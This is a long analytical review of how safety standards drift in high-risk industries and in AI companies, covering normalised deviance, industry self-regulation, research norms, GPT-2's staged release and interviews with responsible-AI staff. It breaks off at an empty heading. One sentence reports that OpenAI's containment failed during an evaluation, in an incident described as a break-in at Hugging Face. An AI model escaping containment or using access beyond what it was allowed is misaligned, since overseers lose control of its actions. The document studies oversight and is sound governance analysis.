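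A single decision can involve both normalisation and deliberate choice. NASA's managers heard a specific warning the night before the launch and chose to reject it, and normalisation explains why they found it unconvincing.

### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them in AI

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms by which deviance becomes normal. They illustrate production pressure and false assurance from past success with the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster, structural secrecy with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the erosion of independent oversight with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

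The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open. Operators had routinely handled small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. When instruments gave contradictory readings, they misunderstood the state of the reactor, and their training had not prepared them for that combination of faults. Barkett and colleagues argue that information about the danger existed but never reached people with the knowledge and authority to act on it. Most scholars instead attribute the accident to a system so complex and tightly connected that small faults could combine and spread. Barkett and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary.

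Boeing modified the 737 because it was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would spare airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more power and made it depend on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers.

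The 737 MAX is an awkward example of safety standards slipping unintentionally. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns, which sounds closer to a deliberate choice.

They then apply all four mechanisms to AI companies, but the evidence for the links is uneven.

| Mechanism | How it would work in an AI company | Support for the link |
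|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Staff come to regard a test that may delay a release as an obstacle | Mostly theory |
| False assurance from past success | Each release without a disaster makes stricter tests harder to argue for | AI evidence that tests miss dangerous behaviour, but analogy for the effect of past releases |
| Structural secrecy | Safety findings do not reach or influence the people who decide on releases | Accounts by safety researchers who resigned |
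| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks | AI evidence, mainly the companies' published policies |

On production pressure, Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof in AI has shifted just as it did at NASA. They cite four works, including the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Three of the four appeared before ChatGPT, and none is a study of how a company decided to release a particular model. The claim may be true, but these sources can't establish it.

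OpenAI's report on the break-in at Hugging Face has been cited as evidence of false assurance. The incident showed that OpenAI's containment could fail during an evaluation. To show false assurance, an investigator would also need evidence that OpenAI's staff had become less careful because earlier releases hadn't caused a disaster.

The evidence on oversight is stronger, since the companies wrote their own safety frameworks and published them. But "erosion" is a doubtful description, because the FAA had decades of experience and gave up some of its independence, whereas AI developers have never had a comparable regulator. A government that wants AI oversight has to build an expert agency from scratch rather than restore the independence of an existing one.

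Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI companies are in a worse position because mechanisms that appeared separately in the historical cases now appear together. Vaughan's research contradicts this, since she found schedule pressure, reassurance from past safe flights, structural secrecy and weak safety oversight all at NASA.

All three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they state that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. To estimate how often, a researcher would also have to include organisations that drifted for years without an accident and organisations that noticed the drift and corrected it. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review makes it more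 plausible that the mechanisms are common, but it was qualitative and gives no failure rate.

AI companies also know more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They employ safety teams and publish research on how their own systems could fail. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the organisation stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

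### A voluntary code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

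*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to reduce waste, for example, but could do so by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing. A board member of the association described this as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

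To test whether the code worked, King and Lenox used a government register in which American factories must report toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

Firms with higher emissions than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. High emitters generally improved faster than cleaner firms, but in the main analysis members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that relied on firms joining or leaving after 1990, and it found no significant effect. Their results are therefore better evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm.

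The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress was faster after 1990, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the code existed. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to non-members. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

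King and Lenox argue that a code without penalties attracts companies that want its reputation without doing the work. If outsiders can't tell the members apart, a careless company gets the same credit as a careful one. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had also identified collective-action problems in the programme.

King and Lenox's models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, and emissions are only one of the subjects that the code covered. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, so the findings apply only to the early version of the codes.

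### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees regards INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to one utility chief executive's remark that each operator was a hostage of all the others. Utilities could make electricity in other ways, so another serious accident might have led the public to demand that every nuclear plant close.

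The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect plants, and by 2010 it had done more than 1,200 inspections, an average of over 16 per plant. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) draws on Rees's research to describe an annual meeting, held after the inspections, where INPO's president shows chief executives how each company's plants rank, from one to five. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment".

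The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees found that the reports were tactful because INPO's officials did not want to upset the chief executives they worked for. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said that discussions became more candid. This suggests that publishing an inspection doesn't always make it more honest, but when reports are confidential, the public can't check whether an inspector is too lenient.

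INPO increased its pressure on Philadelphia Electric in stages over the company's Peach Bottom plant. Inspectors found that the plant's managers were not enforcing standards, and they found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but another inspection found many faults. INPO then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticised the senior managers. The company's board pushed them into early retirement, and their successors carried out the reforms.

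Several features distinguished INPO from Responsible Care as King and Lenox studied it.

| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company | The company itself | Visiting inspectors |
| Pressure on poor performers | Persuasion and offers of help | Low rankings in front of other chief executives, and demands to shut plants or replace managers |
| Power behind the scheme | Expulsion, which the association had not used | A government regulator that could close a plant |
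| Likely effect of one company's accident | Damage to the industry's reputation | A threat to the survival of the whole industry |
| Competition between companies | Ordinary commercial rivalry | Limited, because most utilities served separate regions |

People disagree about which factor did most to make the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, effective. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the involvement of top executives and confidential inspections, not federal authority or penalties. The chairman of a company that owned a nuclear plant agreed, but he had an interest in showing that the industry could regulate itself. King and Lenox emphasise the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered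 a shutdown. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, points to insurance, because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover.

Critics doubt that the regulator was so formidable. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, took the title of *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure. If the critics are right, pressure from other companies may have contributed more to INPO's success than King and Lenox suppose.

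American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% by 2010. Taylor and Wolak also cite research showing that unplanned shutdowns became less frequent, with the largest improvement at the plants that had been most prone to them. But INPO wasn't the only change, as fewer and more experienced companies came to run the plants, the NRC changed its oversight, and new pricing rules rewarded plants for running more. Every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did.

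Safety and profit were also compatible for much of this period, because a reliable reactor sells more electricity. Taylor and Wolak warn that the two can conflict when electricity prices rise sharply and an owner is tempted to keep running a plant that needs repair. A developer with a profitable AI model that needs more testing faces a similar temptation.

AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO, since there are only a few leading developers and one company's accident might hurt them all. In a presentation on whether other industries could copy INPO, its chief executive, James Ellis, listed conditions that are harder to reproduce. Nuclear operators had all been transformed by the same accident, faced little competition, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The evaluators Anthropic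 has agreed to admit could do some of what INPO's inspectors do, but someone would need the power to act on their findings.

### Differences that limit the comparison

AI changes much faster than the technologies in these histories. NASA's engineers watched the same type of joint over 24 flights, and nuclear operators took decades to improve their reactors. An AI company may replace its best model several times during a dispute as long as the one at Peach Bottom. Bad habits have less time to form around one model, but a good record with an old model is also weaker evidence about a new one.

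AI companies also have few settled standards to deviate from. Engineers can measure an eroded O-ring and compare it with the design. But when a model behaves oddly in a test, its developer may not know whether this is a warning or normal behaviour. The clearest baseline is often the company's own safety framework, which it can rewrite.

Barkett and colleagues therefore propose studying those revisions over time. If companies are learning, changes should follow new information about safety, but if deviance is becoming normal, rules should loosen after competitive events such as a rival's release. They have not yet carried out the study. The two patterns could be hard to separate because a rival's release may also contain new information about safety.

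The size of the possible harm is even less clear. King and Lenox could count pounds of toxic chemicals because the law required factories to report them, and they note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable register, and its possible harms range from a wrong answer to a catastrophe. A company may have good reason to refuse an expensive precaution against a small harm, but if the harm is very large, the industry can't safely wait to learn from an accident, as nuclear operators did. Barkett and colleagues warn that a bad enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover, or be too obscure for investigators to explain.

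## Studies of research papers and conferences: the norms of the AI field

AI researchers have few settled standards for how safe a model should be, but they have firm shared expectations about what makes research good. They admire a record score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems used to compare systems, and they credit an idea to whoever publishes it first. These norms can hold back safety work even if nobody opposes it. Suppose two doctoral students have the same idea for a better image generator. One publishes at once, and the other spends four months studying how people might misuse it. By then the idea is no longer new, so the careful student has lost a publication that would have helped them find a job. Whatever benefit the delay brings goes to the public, but only the student is worse off for it. Students therefore face the same collective-action problem as competing companies,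 even if all of them think misuse studies are worth doing.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that an overemphasis on performance influences which projects later researchers choose, and so pushes the field further towards performance and away from other goals.

### What highly cited papers value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) tried to measure what the field values. They took the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the most prestigious long-running machine-learning conferences. Researchers write these papers to persuade reviewers from their own community, so the text shows what they expect their peers to reward. The team annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, marking every quality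 that a sentence presented as desirable.

Performance was the value praised most often, in 96% of the papers, followed by generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%. Most papers also praised building on past work, quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, which the team had looked for specifically. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no social need that the work might serve, and only 4% argued rigorously for such a connection. Two papers mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one of those discussed it.

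Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time about which values a paper expressed, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. They agreed more closely about whether a paper discussed harm or social need, so those results are more reliable.

Birhane and colleagues found no mention of surveillance or deepfakes in the sampled papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video. These papers can't be excused as too abstract to have a particular harm worth discussing. That argument is more plausible for many other machine-learning papers, such as those proving how fast an algorithm converges, whose results could contribute to almost anything.

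A more serious limitation is that every paper in the sample was highly cited. The results therefore can't show that an emphasis on performance earns citations, because rarely cited papers may emphasise it just as much. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science, but left the relationship between values, citations and funding for future work. The figures from Birhane and colleagues also stop in 2019, before most of the public had heard of language models.

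### Who writes and pays for the research

Companies have become much more prominent in the research community since 2000. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Its share of the largest models rose the most, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which defines large models more broadly, put the share made by industry-only teams at about 81% in 2022. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a count in which companies produced all ten of the largest models of 2023.

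Companies also fund academics. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked whether 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They relied mostly on the professors' personal websites. They found that 77 professors had received such funding and 72 had not, and the paper's figure of 52% covers only these 149. They could not tell for the other 118, so the share of all 267 could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 had taken company money, to 73%, if all of them had.

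Among professors who had published on AI ethics, Abdalla and Abdalla found that 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received company money. The share was also 58% among all AI professors in their data, so these figures don't show that companies single out their potential critics. When they also counted graduate funding and past jobs, 32 of the 33 ethics professors had some financial connection to the companies. This measure is very broad, since a single student internship counts.

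The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. But Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research, since no litigation has opened those companies' files as it did in the tobacco cases. They argue that money can influence a field without such intent, because researchers who need grants will lean towards questions that a funder likes. They cite leaked documents showing that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", which is direct evidence about Google employees but much weaker evidence about professors with Google grants.

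Company funding is less common when measured by papers instead of people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that industry funded 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are compatible with the survey of the four universities, which counts any professor who has had even one company grant in their career. But *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites research showing that articles involving private companies receive about twice as many citations as others. Companies may be buying influence, or they may be hiring and funding people who would have written influential papers anyway.

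### Which risks company researchers publish about

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) brought the evidence up to March 2025. The researchers collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 onward by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

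Safety research made up 16% of companies' papers, compared with 12% of universities', and the companies' safety research was cited far more. But company researchers concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and on testing, mostly before a model's public release. The ethics and bias research in the sample came largely from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in actual use. They found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that the companies "severely neglect" these risks. Dividing their counts for each subject by the total number of papers gives more mixed results.

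| Subject | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

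Relative to their total output, company researchers wrote about errors twice as often as academics did, and about misinformation a third as often. This fits the theory of externalities, since errors annoy paying customers while misinformation mostly harms other people, but the numbers are small. The two groups wrote equally little about persuasion and flattery, which suggests that commercial pressure is at most part of the explanation.

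The keyword search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and risks.

The larger problem is that a company can study a risk and never publish the result. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding work back for competitive reasons. A gap in the published record could mean that a company is ignoring a subject, or studying it privately because the findings are commercially useful or legally awkward. It could also mean that the researchers think other dangers matter more. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes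 ahead of everyday harms, but counting papers can't separate the two. To do that, an outsider would need internal research plans or interviews with the people who chose the projects.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI deliberately broke the field's norm that developers publish their models in full. It had built GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but it released only a version 8% as large. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

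Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, objected that it would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop a malicious group from copying the model.

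The digital rights group EFF objected to how OpenAI had withheld the full model. OpenAI had let some journalists use it but not the academics who could have studied its dangers, and it had published a list of possible harms instead of a proper risk assessment. OpenAI had also compared its decision to "responsible disclosure", in which a security researcher keeps quiet about a software flaw until the manufacturer has fixed it. But no manufacturer can fix society's vulnerability to fake news, so EFF saw no end to the wait. It also feared that large companies would take OpenAI's example as permission to publish less.

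People who worked on AI policy mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They didn't necessarily think GPT-2 was dangerous, but they wanted researchers to practise caution before a more dangerous model arrived. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* also defended the decision, on the grounds that AI research can't progress sustainably unless developers consider how people might misuse what they release.

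OpenAI adopted a staged release in May, publishing a larger version that month, another in August and the full model in November. It also gave selected partners early access to study the bigger versions. Meanwhile, several researchers reproduced all or part of the work. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. CSET's account is some evidence that persuasion alone can sustain a new norm for a while, although a norm that depends on persuading everyone able to break it will fail as soon as one person refuses.

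When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, and the feared wave of fake text had not appeared. People who dislike warnings about AI often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. But the public had only had the smaller versions until then, so the report could not show what would happen once anyone could download the largest one. Misuse might also have been rare because OpenAI had held the model back. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

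There was better evidence that releasing the full model added little danger. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, and the version already available scored 6.72. OpenAI could make this comparison only because it had released the model in stages.

The machine-learning community did not agree on a firm rule in 2019, but staged release remained in use. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outsiders audit a model during a staged release, and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. If the developer chooses, an auditor may fear losing access after reporting something unflattering. In 2022 Stability AI began with limited access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but after 12 days somebody leaked the model's weights, the numbers needed to run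 it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses this case to show that a staged release also needs good security.

EFF's fear that companies would publish less also looks reasonable, since Google DeepMind later published less. GPT-2 may not have caused this, because companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. But outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is withholding a model for safety or to protect a trade secret, so when some companies withhold models for safety, others can use safety as a respectable excuse for protecting trade secrets.

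### Broader-impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, including ethical questions and possible consequences for society. A year later, the conference replaced the statement with a checklist that asks, among many questions about methods and reproducibility, whether the authors have discussed potential negative effects on society.

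Birhane and colleagues mention the objection that impact statements are merely a "bureaucratic constraint". They also list wider arguments that researchers make against this kind of exercise: that long-term effects are too hard to predict, that social effects lie outside a machine-learning researcher's expertise, and that the blame for harm belongs to whoever misuses a system. These arguments are strongest for theoretical work and much weaker for something like a face-swapping tool, since foreseeing its likely abuses takes no special training.

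The question about harm remained after the change, but in a form that takes less effort to answer. A checklist reminds authors of things they may have forgotten and doesn't force a theorist to invent a social consequence. But it also makes decoupling easy, since an author can tick a box after finishing the research and change nothing about it.

The 2018 and 2019 papers in the values study provide a baseline from just before the requirement, when almost no highly cited paper mentioned harm. Repeating the same annotation on later papers would show whether authors now mention it more often. They almost certainly would in a year when the conference made them, so it would be more useful to check whether anybody acted on the answers, such as whether reviewers ever rejected a paper because of its likely harm, or authors ran an extra test because they knew the question was coming. If the quality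 of the answer never affects a paper's chances of acceptance, the doctoral student who spends four months on misuse is no better off than before.

### The case for openness and benchmarks

The norms of the field also protect the public in some ways. When developers publish their models and methods, people with no stake in the product can look for faults. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented racial and gender biases in commercial face recognition systems. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cite this work as an example of what outside researchers can do, and warn that academics will struggle to repeat it if they have neither access to companies' systems nor the resources to build their own. EFF argued that companies have commercial reasons to keep data and code secret, and that an open research culture is one of the few pressures on them to publish anyway.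 A developer who resists a proposal to restrict publication may therefore be defending outside scrutiny.

The risk of releasing a model openly grows with its abilities, because a developer can't take it back once people have downloaded it. So it makes sense to decide separately whether to give access to researchers and whether to give it to everyone. OpenAI's critics in 2019 mostly wanted the full model made public, but EFF said that OpenAI should at least give it to academics, which would have met much of the objection about scrutiny without giving the model to spammers.

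Benchmarks have a similar defence, because any company can call its model the best in the world, but rivals can check a score on a public test. Competition over scores could also help safety. Researchers might compete over how rarely a model helps with a crime if somebody built a respected test for it. But people then work on the test instead of the problem. Birhane and colleagues complain that researchers reuse the same datasets for years, even when the data poorly represent the conditions in which people will use the systems, and that the field gives little credit for novelty to anyone who points this out. If a safety benchmark became outdated in the same way, developers would still get credit for passing it long after it had stopped measuring the danger.

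## Interviews and testimony from inside AI companies

People who worked at a company may know why it left a risk unstudied, which counting papers can't reveal. Researchers have published interviews with technology staff about ethics and safety since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners that appeared up to August 2025. It reports that staff had become more aware of possible harms and that companies had made the work of preventing them more professional and routine, but that the people who do this work often still lack training and support. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which might have softened their conclusions, though the finding about weak support is unfavorable to employers.

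About two-thirds of the studies used interviews, with 27 people on average, which is too few to show how common a problem is. Only two studies ran a controlled experiment.

### Whom the researchers interviewed

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed what they call "ethics owners", mostly staff whose job includes responsibility for ethics across a company. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) chose people whose work on fairness or accountability directly affected machine-learning products. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) mainly interviewed staff who were trying to bring ethics into product development. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) took a broader approach, asking software engineers, including some outside the technology industry, about any ethical concern they had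 had at work.

| Study | People | Employers | Main limit of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 interviews | Companies with over 1,000 staff and a large office in California | Mostly team leaders and senior staff |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 interviews in late 2019 | 19 organisations that build or use AI | Recruited through contacts, and mostly in the US |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviews | Technology and consulting companies with 6,000 or more staff | Over 150 people contacted, many of whom declined |
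| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey responses and 21 interviews in 2022 | Organisations of all sizes | Volunteers who had something to report |

Many of the people who declined interviews with Ali and colleagues cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews may be missing the worst cases, or ordinary ones in which a review worked as intended. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so outsiders hear much more about failures than about harm that staff prevented.

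All four studies appeared by mid-2023 and deal mostly with fairness, privacy and surveillance, so they can't establish how a leading AI developer handles a warning about catastrophic risk today. But they describe in detail how safety work can fail even when most of the people involved approve of it.

### Why avoided harm earns no credit

One of the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said that technology companies reward employees for revenue, launches and user engagement, such as clicks. These figures don't show accidents that were avoided. Most of the practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study said they had no measure that captured the value of their work, and 11 of the 26 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Some of the volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews.

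Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month's delay costs a product team $1 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $500 million. On average the delay saves $5 million. But 99 times out of 100 the accident wouldn't have happened anyway, and the manager who approved the delay has lost $1 million with no visible benefit. A manager who has to meet quarterly targets may therefore refuse a precaution that would benefit the company, even if the accident would harm no one outside it.

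An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James had to prove that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing its users down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept favouring engagement. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that the field's preference for numbers also leads people to discount complaints based on personal experience. Managers who insist on numbers will tend to deal first with the harms that are easiest to count.

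Some staff get around this by making a business case. A participant in Ali and colleagues' study avoids the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offers to help engineers make a better product. A researcher in Widder and colleagues' study feared that software for identifying people by their faces would lead to surveillance and biased results. He persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, partly by arguing that the team was too small for the harder project. Such arguments work when the safer product is also easier to build or sell, so they are of little use when safety only costs the company money and the benefit goes to outsiders.

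Misunderstanding also contributed to the resistance. Product teams often assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate, but a trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that this didn't happen in practice. The engineers had a stronger complaint, which was that the standards were unclear. When they asked what score a model needed on a fairness test, such as 80% or 85%, the ethics staff often had no answer. Many interviewees thought regulation could supply a standard, though some feared that a uniform rule would make matters worse, for instance by forcing every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

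### Advice without the power to stop a release

At most of the companies Ali and colleagues heard about, ethics staff could recommend changes but not require them. Product managers controlled the time and money for those changes, and executives set launch dates with investors in mind. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would defend her team if it got in the way of a launch. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their own company.

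A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each product team had its own standards and the company reviewed every launch. He added, fairly, that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias, so its own reviews had either missed the problem or let it through.

Product teams often called in ethics staff only after training a model, shortly before its release. A problem that one conversation might have solved at the design stage could then mean new data, more training and a missed deadline. The product team comes to see the reviewers as a source of delay, which gives it a reason to put off the next review. One ethics worker thought involving ethics staff early would remove most of the anger.

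At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several groups proposed that individual employees, oversight committees and board members should all be able to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule them. Participants had chosen to attend because they already cared about the subject. Their proposal would directly address the lack of authority, but it would also let one mistaken reviewer permanently block a useful product, so a company might reasonably want some form of appeal.

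Giving ethics staff only an advisory role fits Hannan and Freeman's theory of structural inertia, but the interviews contain exceptions. A few people interviewed by Ali and colleagues described companies that require an impact assessment at the start of a project and send any "sensitive use" to a committee for approval. Most of them liked the system, and one said it caught problems that staff might otherwise have missed.

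### When reorganisation breaks up the work

Staff without formal power depend on their relationships with influential people. One ethics worker would find out who had influence in a product team before presenting his results, then make sure those people attended. A reorganisation can suddenly end such relationships. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't get the knowledge he needed to avoid repeating old projects.

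Safety work can suffer without anybody opposing it when companies reorganise to move faster or to follow changing priorities. Frequent reorganisations may also worsen what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, since a new manager may not know which warnings the last one received. There is less evidence for this mechanism than for launch pressure. Several people complained to Ali and colleagues about reorganisations, but the most detailed account comes from one intern.

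### The personal cost of objecting

An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. They often mentioned Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers who had documented bias in face recognition, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her.

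How companies respond to an employee's objection depends heavily on what the objection is about. Widder and colleagues describe a programmer who noticed a safety problem in a simulation of construction cranes. His company investigated at once and found a data-entry error. The same programmer later worked on flood-insurance software that rounded off the location of houses, which would have wrongly denied some owners cover. He suggested that the software flag borderline cases for a further check, but the client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another engineer, at a payday lender, saw no point in complaining because he objected to the lender's whole business.

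If AI developers behave in the same way, a safety researcher will find it much easier to get a dangerous answer removed from a chatbot than to persuade the company to delay its next model. The company wants to fix the dangerous answer anyway, but a delay would interfere with its main business.

Refusing sometimes worked. A developer of hospital software told his manager that he would rather be fired than install a rushed update that might endanger patients, and the managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. Resigning had mixed results. One company hired somebody else, while a client cancelled another project after the engineer left. Engineers who had no savings or whose visas depended on their jobs found it harder to take such risks. Staff at leading AI companies are usually well paid and can find other work, but many own shares in their employer, which gives them a different reason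 to keep quiet.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, and they make no claim about how common those concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) offers some evidence on frequency. It reports a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half of whom said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Regret is a weak measure of ethical concern, however, and this figure doesn't show whether the developers raised the matter or how their companies responded.

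### Counting safety staff

A simple way to judge a company's priorities is to count its safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, compared with a total staff of about 5,300 at Anthropic alone. Olson calls the underlying figures a "rough estimate" of how the companies are staffed.

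Any such number depends on who counts as safety staff. A company with 100 full-time safety researchers devotes as much labour to safety as one where 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety tests, but a count of job titles would give 100 for the first and zero for the second. It would also have missed the 11 volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study. Such a count can also be too high, because a researcher with "safety" in their title may spend much of the week making a product more useful.

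Headcount also doesn't measure authority. Ten people who can stop a release may prevent more harm than a hundred who can only write a memo. A company that wanted to settle the question could publish a clearly defined count of its safety staff, along with the computing power they receive and the number of releases they have delayed.

### Newer interviews, including staff at leading developers

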